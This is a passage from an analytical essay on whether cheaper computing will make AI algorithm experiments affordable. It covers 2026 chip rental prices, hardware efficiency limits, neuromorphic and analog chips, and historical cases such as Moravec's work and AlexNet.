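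Cutting the seller's profit margin may save more. At the end of 2025, a dollar spent on Google's TPU v6e, which Google designs for its own data centres, bought about 2.5 times as much performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. Epoch attributes part of that gap to Nvidia's relatively high margin. It also warns that the comparison overstates Google's advantage, because it prices Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's at what customers pay Nvidia. Google has recently begun selling these chips to outsiders, who will presumably pay more than Google does. Competition could still force Nvidia's prices down, but eliminating a margin is a one-time saving, so it cannot sustain a trend for decades as better chips have.

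The chip's purchase price also accounts for only part of the rent. If an H100 costs $26,000 and runs continuously for six years, the chip comes to about 50 cents an hour. The rest of the $2.74 hourly rent covers the server around it, the network, the building, electricity, interest, idle hours and the owner's profit. A chip with twice the performance per dollar therefore doesn't halve the cost of a run unless these other costs fall as well.

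### Why rents rose in 2026

SemiAnalysis found that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, which would have raised the cost of the example run from $354,000 to $490,000. Until late 2025 most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to fall sharply as Blackwell chips arrived. Nearly all the spare capacity had gone by the end of February, and customers had already booked everything due to come online before August or September. SemiAnalysis helps laboratories find chips to rent and sells data on rents, so it has some interest in a dramatic story, but other price series also show rents rising. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports figures that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz took from the price tracker Ornn, which show that rents had risen since January by 35% for the H100, 120% for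 the B200 and 160% for the H200. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than it had at the start of the year.

A shortage of memory chips was one cause. In the first quarter of 2026, the contract prices of two common kinds were heading for four and five times their level a year earlier. Server manufacturers, worried about their margins, raised their own prices by more than the extra cost of the parts. Some rental companies then decided that new servers would not pay for themselves, and delayed or abandoned their plans, even though customers were waiting for the capacity.

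The other main cause was demand for running finished models (inference). SemiAnalysis points to image and video generators and above all to AI agents, programs that work through long tasks and call a model repeatedly. The most visible example was Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and the company's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in about a quarter. The large laboratories also renewed their contracts for old H100s instead of letting them return to the market. A researcher who wants to test an unproven algorithm has to outbid these customers, who earn money from every hour they rent.

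Electricity is cheap, but power limits how quickly anyone can add capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025 and was using 1.9 gigawatts, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity for the example run would cost about $23,000, or roughly 4% of the run's cost at October's rent. The difficulty is building and connecting the data centres. S&P Global Energy cites an estimate that expected shipments of AI servers will require more than 60 gigawatts of additional data-centre capacity by the end of 2030, over thirty times what OpenAI was using. SemiAnalysis found that demand for computing was also raising the prices of data-centre space and gas turbines. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) expects costs to rise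 further because borrowing is getting more expensive and political resistance to construction is growing.

By the end of November the chip rental market was weakening. The United States had tightened its rules on exporting advanced chips to South-east Asia and announced a clampdown on overseas rentals to Chinese firms, and The Business Times reported that Asian data centres were seeking American customers for the capacity this left idle. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply". Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, reported that SpaceX had cut its rent for Blackwell chips from $15.50 an hour to about $11. In *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, The Information cited brokers who said some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they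 had committed to.

Reports disagree on how far rents have fallen. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Taiwanese account of The Information's reporting, quotes an executive who saw rents on multi-year contracts drop by 30% to 40% within weeks. The same article reports that Ornn's hourly price for the B200 fell only 8.8% between 8 and 24 November. *周末鬼故事多一則？*, from Taiwan's UDN, relays TechCrunch's finding that the main price indexes had stayed fairly stable, with the caution that they draw mostly on specialist rental companies rather than the giant cloud providers. The B300's rent would have to fall another 37% from its late-November level to return to its level a year earlier, so only the steepest of these reported cuts would undo the rise.

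Demand may weaken further. Phillips reports that the prices companies charge for AI output fell sharply in 2026 because of cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Usage surged, but customers' spending on AI slowed, most of all among the heaviest users. A slump would make chips cheaper for experimenters to rent, but it would also shrink the revenue that funds most experiments, which in recent years has mattered more than chip prices.

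### Bigger budgets and cheaper chips

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025, from 103,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million. Price-performance improving at 49% a year would account for a factor of 2.2, so the remaining factor of nearly 8 must come from higher spending. This split is approximate because OpenAI rents most of its chips and uses a mix of old and new ones. Its electricity use suggests a similar split, since it rose more than ninefold, from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts, while compute per watt less than doubled.

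The whole market followed the same pattern. According to Epoch's sales figures, spending on AI chips rose from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, about 16 times as much after inflation. Performance per dollar rose 2.5 times over the same period. Buyers therefore got about 40 times as much compute in the last quarter as in the first, mostly because they spent more.

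OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference, whereas research took the larger share in 2024. So when a company's products are popular, the number of experiments it can run grows more slowly than its total compute.

The distinction matters because the argument from cheap computing relies on extrapolating a price. The price can keep falling for decades, allowing every university and small company to run more trials, whereas budgets grow only for those who can raise the money and cannot keep growing at the recent rate for long. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Three more years of tripling would bring its annual spending to $1.35 trillion. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) also warn in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that a shortage of power or capital, or the growth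 of the economy as a whole, may come to limit compute. If budgets level off while the price trend continues, the annual growth in a laboratory's compute would drop from about fourfold to about one and a half times. A forecaster who takes the fast growth of 2023 to 2025 as evidence of falling prices will expect far too many experiments in the 2030s.

Higher rents also reduce how much compute a bigger budget buys. If a company tripled its spending while its rents rose by half, it would get only twice the compute.

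### What better software saves

Software can lower the cost of an experiment in two ways. Faster code raises the share of peak performance that the chips achieve, and better training methods reduce the FLOP needed to reach a given result.

For the second, Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5 times a year, compared with 1.5 times a year from cheaper chips. The economists attribute the whole decline to algorithmic progress, but if the two measurements used different hardware, faster chips account for some of it. They add that a fuller account would consider how well models perform on practical tasks and whether the gains depend on model size. GPT-2 is very small by present standards, and engineers have had seven years to learn how to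 train models like it.

This kind of saving makes it cheaper to repeat a known result. A brain-scale run is a fixed amount of arithmetic, so the saving doesn't lower its price, but the researcher should get a better model for the same money. It is unclear how much of the saving would carry over to the undiscovered algorithm Byrnes has in mind, because people found these improvements by working on language models.

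AI systems are now good at the first kind of saving, at least on a small scale. Anthropic tests its models by having them speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average gain was about threefold in May 2025 and 52-fold by April 2026. The size of the gain depends heavily on how slow the original code was, so nobody could expect as much on a large commercial run. If the chips already achieve 40% of their peak, faster code can speed up the run by at most 2.5 times, and any further gain would have to come from doing less arithmetic.

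A researcher with a new idea would probably start with slow code, however. Engineers have spent years fitting the standard language-model design to Nvidia's chips, and a radically different algorithm would start without the benefit of that work. If its first version achieved only 5% of the chips' peak speed, the 3 × 10^23 FLOP run would cost $4.6 million at October's H100 rent, eight times the $571,000 in the table. An AI system that could tune unfamiliar code to the usual 40% would save the researcher about $4 million on each run, as much as five years of falling chip prices would save at Epoch's rate.

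## Physical limits and new kinds of chip

At October 2026 rents, the example run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP costs $571,000, of which only about $23,000 is for electricity. The run could become ten times cheaper without using less energy if all the other costs fell sixteenfold. It could not become a hundred times cheaper that way, because $5,700 would buy only a quarter of the electricity. Making it more than about 25 times cheaper requires chips that use less energy as well as cost less.

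Today, a chip that only saves energy would do little to lower the cost of an experiment. If a chip used no electricity but cost as much as an H100 to buy and house, an experiment would cost 4% less, though the chip would also ease the power shortage that slows data centre construction. Most makers of new kinds of chip advertise energy savings, so their figures are a weaker guide to the cost of an experiment than they appear.

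### Why moving data costs more than arithmetic

A chip sends a bit by charging or discharging a wire, which takes more energy if the wire is longer. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) collected typical figures for the energy modern chips use in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*. The table converts their figures per bit to figures per 16-bit number. A picojoule is a trillionth of a joule.

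| Operation on a 16-bit number | Picojoules | Multiple of the arithmetic cost |
|---|---|---|
| One arithmetic operation | 0.15 | 1 |
| Sending it across a chip | 9.6 | 64 |
| Reading it from main memory | 80 | about 530 |
| Sending it off the chip | 16 to 160 | about 110 to 1,100 |

The gap has grown as transistors have shrunk. A smaller transistor takes less energy to switch, but a centimetre of wire needs as much charge at a given voltage as it did in 2007, and newer chips contain more wire.

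Engineers reduce the energy spent on memory reads by using each number many times once the chip has fetched it. At its peak an H100 draws 700 watts and does 10^15 operations a second, which is 0.7 picojoules per operation, far less than one read from memory. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) gives a range for whole systems of 10 to 100 picojoules for a multiplication and an addition together. The H100's peak implies 1.4 picojoules for the pair, so the higher range presumably describes older chips or work that reuses data poorly.

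During training, a chip can apply each weight (a parameter that multiplies an input) to thousands of tokens at once. A finished model generates its answer one token at a time, so the chip has to read the weights again for each token. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of chip designs, attributes the slowness of general-purpose chips at generating tokens mainly to memory rather than arithmetic. Designs that put memory closer to the arithmetic circuits should therefore help people who run finished models more than people who train new ones.

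### The gain left in ordinary transistors

Ho and colleagues also estimated how efficient conventional chips could become. They added the energy of switching transistors to the energy of charging wires:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

Capacitance is the charge a wire takes per volt. The researchers gave each quantity a range, such as 30 to 3,000 switches for a 4-bit operation and 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 volts today. They drew values at random from these ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. A multiplier's circuitry grows roughly with the square of the number of bits, so a 16-bit operation uses 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. That gives 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times what the H100 achieves.

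The estimate is very uncertain, with a one-standard-deviation range of about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's energy efficiency. It is also generous, because it counts mainly the short wires inside the arithmetic unit and leaves out data transfers to and from main memory. Graphics chips have doubled their energy efficiency about every 2.7 years, and at that pace a 207-fold gain would take about 21 years.

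*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a more pessimistic floor for conventional chips of about 0.1 picojoules per operation, which would leave the H100 only a sevenfold gain in energy efficiency. It cites Ho and colleagues, but their central estimate works out at about 0.0034 picojoules for a 16-bit operation, some 30 times lower. Either the later paper counts overheads that they left out, or it misstates their result.

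### The brain's 20 watts

A human brain runs on up to 20 watts, while a single Nvidia Blackwell chip draws roughly 1,000, according to *Živčne procesne enote*, an article in the Slovenian computing magazine Monitor. The article warns that direct comparisons are treacherous. Comparing efficiency also requires an estimate of how much computation the brain does. If it does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, it does about 35 times as much computation per joule as an H100 at its peak. At the bottom of Carlsmith's range, 10^13, the H100 is about three times as efficient as the brain, and at the top, 10^17, the brain is 3,500 times as efficient as the H100.

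The comparison also leaves out memory. Storing what a brain has learned would take about 350 Blackwell chips, which would draw about 350 kilowatts but could serve many users at once. The comparison also excludes the server and cooling a chip needs, and the rest of the body, which together with the brain uses about five times as much energy as the brain alone.

For experiments, the energy used in learning is the better comparison. A brain uses about 3,200 kilowatt-hours over eighteen years. At the central estimate, doing the same arithmetic on H100s running at 40% of peak would take about 435,000 kilowatt-hours, including the rest of the data centre, which is nearly 140 times as much. That electricity would cost about $44,000 at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, while renting the chips would cost more than $1 million. The brain shows that far more efficient hardware is physically possible, but matching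 its efficiency would not by itself make experiments cheap.

### What Moravec learned from the Connection Machine

A new chip is useful for trial and error only if it can train models and researchers can change the algorithm freely. Moravec had trouble with the second condition in 1992, as he told the economist Robin Hanson in their 1998 exchange. He spent a sabbatical at Thinking Machines, which made the Connection Machine, a computer built from thousands of tiny processors linked in a grid. He tried half a dozen ways to fit his robot-mapping program onto a model with 4,096 processors. The program repeatedly had to line up two separate grids, and communication between processors was so slow that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation.

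According to Moravec, other users had the same experience, and the machines in AI laboratories sat mostly unused. He had seen the same thing happen with special-purpose computers for robot vision. Their hardware and software took about five years to become usable, and by then ordinary computers offered the same power for less money.

Dan Clemmensen, a systems architect, accepted that history but thought programmable logic chips, whose circuits an engineer can rearrange with software, might be an exception. Deep Blue used 256 special circuits to evaluate chess positions, and Clemmensen guessed that each would fit on a $20 programmable chip. An engineer could therefore add Deep Blue's power to a good desktop computer for less than $6,000, and reprogram the chips later for other problems. Moravec agreed that special hardware is sometimes worthwhile, as in modems and graphics, but pointed out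 that software was already replacing modem chips. Clemmensen replied that hardware makers move on to harder tasks.

Nvidia's AI chips descend from graphics hardware for video games, so Clemmensen was right that specialized hardware could succeed, but wrong about which kind. Graphics chips succeeded where the Connection Machine failed partly because they speed up arithmetic that many different algorithms need, and partly because programmers could write new software for them.

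### Neuromorphic machines

Neuromorphic chips imitate the way brain cells communicate. An artificial neuron adds up its incoming signals and sends a spike only when the total passes a threshold. The chip stores the strength of each connection next to the neuron that uses it, so it doesn't have to fetch the value from distant memory. TechTarget's *Is neuromorphic computing the future of AI hardware?* explains that a neuron that receives no signal uses almost no power, whereas a graphics chip uses energy multiplying zeros.

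Intel delivered Hala Point to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States in 2024. Intel (2024) describes it as the largest neuromorphic system in the world at the time, with up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses on at most 2,600 watts. Matching the brain's 10^14 synapses would take about 780 of these machines, which would draw about 2 megawatts but could run their neurons up to 20 times faster than a brain does.

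Intel measured Hala Point's efficiency at 15 trillion 8-bit operations a second per watt, about five times the H100's peak. But the test used a network that did no useful work, and engineers had removed 90% of its connections, fed it random noise, and set it up so that only 10% of its neurons were active at a time. The figure also seems to include operations that the machine skipped, since Intel gives its top speed as 20 quadrillion operations a second but says it can process 380 trillion synapses a second, about a fiftieth as many. On a network with nothing to skip, Hala Point would probably be less efficient than an H100.

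Intel hopes later machines will let language models keep learning from new data instead of being retrained from scratch, but it has not shown that they can. Most researchers cannot test this themselves because Intel does not plan to sell Hala Point, according to The Next Platform's *Sandia pushes the neuromorphic AI envelope with Hala Point supercomputer* (2024).

SpiNNaker2, a chip designed in Dresden, gives researchers more freedom to change the algorithm because its cores run ordinary code. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Deploys SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic System* (2025) describes a chip with 153 Arm processor cores, the type used in most phones, plus special circuits for machine learning. TU Dresden's *Milestone for energy-efficient AI systems* (2025) describes a machine with 35,000 of these chips and over five million cores. Peddie's *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* (2026)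 reports that a smaller machine called JUBIS, with 656,640 cores, is now at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany.

SpiNNcloud, the company behind JUBIS, renamed itself Sparxity in October 2026. In the announcement, Sparxity (2026) wrote that the machine "is designed to" solve sparse equations ten times faster, cut the energy used by event-based machine learning 18-fold and speed up optimisation 20-fold. Two weeks later, in a funding press release, Sparxity (2026) listed the same three numbers as "reported results" on selected workloads. The numbers are best treated as targets until someone outside the company measures them.

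Sparxity's stated target for its next chip is to run extremely sparse models, which use only a small part of the network at a time, up to 44 times faster. Deutsche Telekom's *T-Systems and Sparxity strengthen Europe’s sovereign AI infrastructure with energy-efficient computing technology* (2026) gives a target date of 2028 for the first installation. Sparxity is designing the chip for inference, so it would do little for training even if it met the speed target.

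None of these results comes from training a large model. Spikes make training awkward because a neuron either fires or doesn't, so a small change to a parameter usually leaves its output unchanged. The standard training method relies on small parameter changes producing small changes in output, so researchers have to use an approximation or train a conventional network elsewhere and convert it to a spiking one.

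Chip designers also have to trade efficiency against flexibility. IO+'s *The future of computing will not be solved by a faster chip* (2026) reports a talk by Paul Detterer, an engineer at the Belgian research centre imec, who acknowledged that his group's first neuromorphic chips were highly efficient but had few applications. Newer designs at imec combine programmable parts with fixed ones and give up some of that efficiency.

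### Computing in memory and with light

Another way to avoid moving a weight is to do the multiplication inside the memory. In the analog version, each memory cell is a resistor whose conductance (how easily it lets current through) represents one weight. The chip applies a voltage for each input. The current through a cell equals the voltage multiplied by the conductance, and currents that meet on the same wire add up to the weighted sum that a neural network needs. Thousands of cells contribute to this sum at once.

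Lee (2026), in *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation*, calculates that bringing computation closer to data cuts energy use by a factor of G^((β − 1)/2). Here G is the ratio of the energy used to move data to the energy used to compute, and β, which lies between 1 and 3, describes how steeply the energy for moving data rises with distance. If G is 100, the theory allows anything from almost no saving, when β is close to 1, to a tenfold saving when β is 2 and a hundredfold saving when β is 3. Lee works for SK Hynix, which makes memory chips.

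Measured gains are smaller. *Unlocking the Brain's Secret* (Patringenaru, 2025) describes NeuRRAM, an in-memory chip that is twice as energy efficient as the best alternatives and as accurate as conventional digital chips. Analog designs lose part of their advantage at the edges of the memory, where converters turn digital numbers into voltages and the resulting currents back into numbers.

Optical chips use light instead of current. The brightness of a beam can represent an input, and a component that lets through a set fraction of the light multiplies it by a weight. A detector then adds up the light that reaches it. Light doesn't have to charge a wire, so sending a signal over a distance takes much less energy. But the chip still needs converters and electronic memory, and optical components are far larger than transistors.

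Ho and colleagues excluded analog, optical and in-memory designs from their limit, so these could in principle beat it. Training a network on such hardware is harder than running one that is already trained. Training repeatedly changes the weights by tiny amounts, which the noise in an analog circuit can swamp, and resistive memory cells are slow to rewrite and eventually wear out. A trained network tolerates noise better, and its weights don't need rewriting.

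Analog and optical chips also limit researchers' freedom to change algorithms, because their arrays essentially only multiply inputs by a table of weights. An ordinary processor beside the array has to do everything else. *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025), another survey, notes that accelerators can lose their energy advantage when a model includes operations they do not support, such as variants of attention and custom normalisation. Tencent's researchers were testing such changes when they tried sigmoid attention and HybridNorm. A laboratory looking for new designs would hit unsupported operations much more often than a company running a standard model.

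### Chips with one model built in

A manufacturer can build a finished model's weights into the chip's wiring. The chip then never has to fetch weights from memory, and multiplying by a fixed number takes a simpler circuit than multiplying by one that can change.

The H100's transistor count suggests that a chip could do the same arithmetic with far fewer transistors. Ho and colleagues calculate that the H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it does in a clock cycle, while a bare 16-bit multiplier might need only 4,800. Even if only a third of the H100's transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is still about ten times the minimum. Much of the excess provides the control and flexibility that let one chip run many programs.

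A chip with fixed weights cannot train anything, and changing its algorithm means manufacturing a new chip, which takes months. By contrast, Karpathy's agent tried a new version of its training code every five minutes. Fixed chips could still help research indirectly, since laboratories use finished models to generate training data and write code. If that work takes a third of a laboratory's research compute and fixed chips took it over at no extra cost, the laboratory could run 1.5 times as many experiments, a useful gain but far less than tenfold.

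### A sceptical forecast from 2023

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) argued that hardware would hold AI back for decades. They judged that hardware was then about five orders of magnitude behind the brain in cost and energy efficiency, and expected it to improve by at most about two orders of magnitude in 15 years. Sanders had studied possible replacements for the transistor as a doctoral student and was working at OpenAI.

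Their gap depends on a very high estimate for the brain, 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. They started from about 10^15 FLOP/s and multiplied it by 1,000, because real neurons are more complicated than artificial ones, and by another 100, because a neuron computes all the time, not only when it fires. At $2.50 an hour for an H100, an AI of that size would cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour to run. Their target was $25 an hour, a price at which it could compete with human workers.

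They projected hardware progress by extending the recent trend. Nvidia's chips had been gaining about 27% a year in performance per dollar, or roughly 38-fold over 15 years. They gave a 98% chance of at least a tenfold gain within 20 years and a 48% chance of a hundredfold gain. They put the chance that a new technology would replace the transistor at global scale by 2043 below 1%. They argued that laboratories working on possible replacements were aiming to double efficiency, not to raise it 10,000-fold, and that any new technology would have to catch up with six decades of refinement before it earned much money.

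Chip prices have since improved faster than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed. If the short trend Epoch AI found, 49% a year, lasted 15 years, the improvement would be about 400-fold. Rental prices have improved more slowly. The cheapest H100 they found in May 2023 cost $4.76 an hour, and by October 2026 the going rate was $2.74, a fall of 42%. A gain of 27% a year would have cut the price by 56%. Their doubts about replacing the transistor look sound so far, since both Hala Point and SpiNNaker2 use conventional transistors.

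Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are pessimistic mostly because their estimate for the brain is at least 100,000 times the central value, and much less because of their view of chips. They were at least 99% sure that if AI as cheap as human labour arrived by 2043, it would be because it needed far less computation than they attributed to the brain. If the brain needs only 10^15 FLOP/s, one H100 can already do the arithmetic for about a ninth of their $25 target, ignoring memory.

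Whether better chips would make trial and error affordable also depends on which estimate is right. On the higher estimate, a run equal to a human upbringing takes 10^30 FLOP, which would have cost about $700 billion in 2023, so each try would still cost $7 billion after a hundredfold improvement. On the central estimate, the same improvement would cut the cost of a brain-scale run from about $1.9 million to $19,000.

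## How access to computing has shaped AI research

Cheaper chips help the search for new algorithms only if researchers use the savings to run more or better experiments and those experiments lead to progress. The history of AI offers some evidence on both points, because the price of computing has fallen throughout it.

### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

AI programs stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990 because the money available for each machine fell as fast as the price of computing power. According to Moravec's *Power and Presence* (1998), American defence money gave AI researchers access to $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s. They had $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s, and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s. For almost all of the 1970s they used one model, the PDP-10, which ran at just under 1 MIPS. Stanford's AI laboratory got a 1.5-MIPS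 machine late in that decade, but only as a gift from the manufacturer.

Cheaper computing let researchers run more experiments in this period. By 1990, a 1-MIPS personal computer cost $1,000, one ten-thousandth the price of a 1960s supercomputer. Researchers with their own workstations no longer had to wait for time on a shared machine. According to Moravec, AI stood still despite the additional experiments because each one was as small as before.

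Personal computers then sped up, reaching 10 MIPS in 1993 and over 100 in 1997. *AI's Sudden Boil*, an update of Moravec's chart, puts the power available to an AI program at 1,000 MIPS in 2000. Moravec gives several examples of what AI programs could do on faster machines. Sphinx II, a speech program that Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated in 1992, could follow any English speaker within a vocabulary of several thousand words. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of special circuits, and had learned to detect words by training on hundreds of hours of recordings. In 1996 the program EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to settle for sixty years. The proof took five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer and would have taken almost five years at 1 MIPS.

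Moravec picked these examples because they succeeded, and he doesn't report how many ideas failed on the faster machines. The programs also used better methods than programs from 1960 did. Still, some of these experiments would have been impractical on the older computers, however good the method.

Researchers at the time disagreed about what was holding them back. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that his adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and that the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec had concluded in the early 1970s that computers were too slow, when his could not process images from two cameras in real time. In 1974 he suggested that engineers could spend ten years and a few billion dollars linking a million of Intel's new microprocessors into one machine, then use it to evolve the missing algorithms.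 No one funded the project, so it never tested which view was right.

### Hanson's objection

In 1998 Hanson objected that Moravec's examples were a biased sample. Many AI researchers had avoided chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting because they thought those fields needed faster machines. They chose problems that seemed to depend on how much knowledge a program had, and attributed their slow progress to the huge amount of knowledge that someone would have to write down. Progress in the fields they avoided would naturally follow computer speed, so it is weak evidence about progress on the problems they chose.

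Moravec replied that these researchers had misjudged their own problems. They had tried to copy the conscious surface of human thought, while most of human intelligence is unconscious and requires enormous amounts of both calculation and accumulated knowledge. Hanson then asked whether faster computers would help anyone acquire the knowledge. Moravec didn't answer that directly. He allowed that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received vastly more computing, but thought that computing set the pace under the conditions of the time. (They also argued about whether fewer researchers with faster machines would do better, which depends on how well computing can replace people.)

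Later developments supported Moravec on the main point. Language models acquire knowledge by training on text, so a problem that had seemed to require decades of writing down facts now depends heavily on computing. But Hanson was right that computing was not enough, because someone had to supply the text. Much of the data came from the web rather than from the new industry of commercial robots that Moravec had expected.

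### AlexNet

The best-known case of cheap hardware reviving an old idea is AlexNet, an image-recognition program from the University of Toronto. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012), Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe training a network of 60 million parameters on 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories. They entered a version of it in an annual contest in which each program makes five guesses per picture. All five of its guesses were wrong for 15.3% of pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

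The main ideas were decades old. A convolutional network applies the same small filters to every patch of an image, so it doesn't have to learn to recognize an edge separately in each part of the image. According to *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020), researchers had such networks in 1982 and combined them in 1989 with backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust each parameter. Backpropagation itself dates from 1963.

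Krizhevsky trained the network in his bedroom at his parents' house on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics cards, which gamers could buy for about $500 each. Training took five to six days and about 5 × 10^17 FLOP, roughly a two-millionth of a lifetime's compute. An H100 could repeat the calculation in about twenty minutes, for less than a dollar at October 2026 rental prices.

The two cards together had about the same peak speed as the fastest supercomputers of 1998, if one instruction counts as one FLOP. So the computing power AlexNet needed had existed for fourteen years, but those supercomputers cost tens of millions of dollars and were too expensive to lend to a graduate student for months of experiments. Krizhevsky spent much of 2012 adjusting the network's settings by trial and error.

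Large collections of labelled images also arrived late. Krizhevsky and colleagues note that until shortly before their work, most held only tens of thousands of images. The contest drew on ImageNet, a collection of over 15 million images labelled by people paid through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small online tasks. Someone with a free supercomputer in 1998 would have had no comparable collection to train on.

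Several newer techniques also mattered. The team used an artificial neuron that outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one through unchanged. In a test on a smaller network, this type reached a given error rate six times faster than the traditional type. On the price trends Carey reports, the price of computing would have taken about three to nine years to fall by the same factor. The team also used dropout, which switches off half the neurons in some layers at random on each training step so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one of them. Dropout roughly doubled the number of training steps needed, so the team used some of its hardware's speed to get a network that did better on new pictures.

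The team measured the effects of some of the changes separately. Doubling the number of filters, which required the second card, cut the error by 1.2 percentage points. Rescaling the neurons' outputs cut it by another 1.2 points, and changing how the network summarises neighbouring outputs cut it by 0.3. Together these account for about a quarter of AlexNet's 10.9-point lead in the contest, although the team measured them on an earlier year's pictures.

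The rest of the lead came from training a large, deep network on a million images, and nobody can divide that between hardware, data and ideas. Without the graphics cards the run would have taken far too long. In 2011 Dan Cireșan's team at the Swiss institute IDSIA had trained a similar type of network 60 times faster on graphics chips than on an ordinary processor, and at that ratio AlexNet would have needed about eleven months. But the team also wrote that they could not have experimented with such large networks using the traditional neurons. They expected their results to improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets to become available." (GPUs are graphics chips.)

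AlexNet fits the argument from cheap computing quite well, because affordable trials let a small group show that an unfashionable method worked. But the group was testing a method it already had, not searching blindly for one, and it needed only a tiny fraction of the computation of a brain-scale run.

### How much of the credit belongs to hardware

In fields where programs can be clearly scored, researchers can roughly divide progress between better hardware and better algorithms. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, looked at chess and Go, physics simulation, the factoring of large numbers, two kinds of mathematical problem-solving and some forms of machine learning. She found that better algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware.

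Her publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports in *"Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" Released* that chess programs gained around 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and that faster hardware was responsible for about half of that. Hardware also accounted for around half of the progress in Go programs, although each doubling of speed helped less than the one before. The factoring record grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades while computing power rose 10,000-fold, but the evidence did not show how much of that growth came from hardware.

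These estimates are noisy, and some of the physics programs were included because their software was known to have improved. Treating the two halves as independent is also a problem, because some algorithms work well only on fast machines, and researchers can't show that they are better until those machines arrive. Faster computers also let people test more variants. In such cases, part of the progress that Grace attributes to algorithms is due to hardware. The near-equal shares could also be a coincidence, or hardware and algorithms could both have improved because more people and money went into them.

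According to *Why early singularities are softer*, Shulman and Sandberg found that the link between better hardware and better AI was fairly weak in many fields, and thought that software improvements often produced bigger jumps. They listed exceptions, including chess, text processing, computer vision and methods that use large datasets.

The exceptions noted in 2010 have since grown into most of the field. AlexNet transformed computer vision two years later, and language models are a form of text processing. The 2010 finding reasonably summarized the evidence at the time, but much of that evidence came from the period when AI programs ran on slow machines or couldn't make use of fast ones. A weak link at that time between computing and progress in a field doesn't show that the link would stay weak once someone found a method that could use more computing.

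### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) argues that methods using more computing have won out throughout the history of AI. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding good results), thinks researchers have repeatedly made the mistake of building human expertise into their programs. This seems the obvious way to improve a program because the computing available to researchers hardly changes during one project. It works for a while and then stops helping, and a simpler method that uses far more computing overtakes it.

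Speech recognition is one of his examples. In the 1970s the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition between speech programs. Some contained hand-written knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but they lost to statistical models that relied less on such knowledge and did much more calculation. In chess, Deep Blue beat Kasparov by searching huge numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of the game. The same happened in Go twenty years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves.

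Sutton's lesson is about how much computing the winning program uses, not how many experiments its inventors ran, so it supports the scaling argument more directly than the argument from cheap computing. He says the old speech methods lost when massive computing became available "and a means was found to put it to good use", but he doesn't explain how people find the means. All his examples are cases where general methods won, so they can't show how many general methods researchers tried and dropped.

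Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the hardware and software of the time, even if it is no better than its rivals. Her main example is the long neglect of neural networks. A neural network needs huge numbers of simple multiplications at once, but ordinary processors work through instructions one after another and spend much of their time moving data to and from memory. The specialised AI machines of the 1980s didn't help, because engineers designed most of them for Lisp and Prolog, languages suited to programs based on written rules. A few companies and laboratories made neural-network chips around 1990, but there were too few customers to pay for improving them.

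Graphics chips, which were designed for games and films, ended the neglect of neural networks by accident. According to Hooker, a team at Google used 16,000 ordinary processor cores in 2012 to train a network that could recognise cats, and a year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

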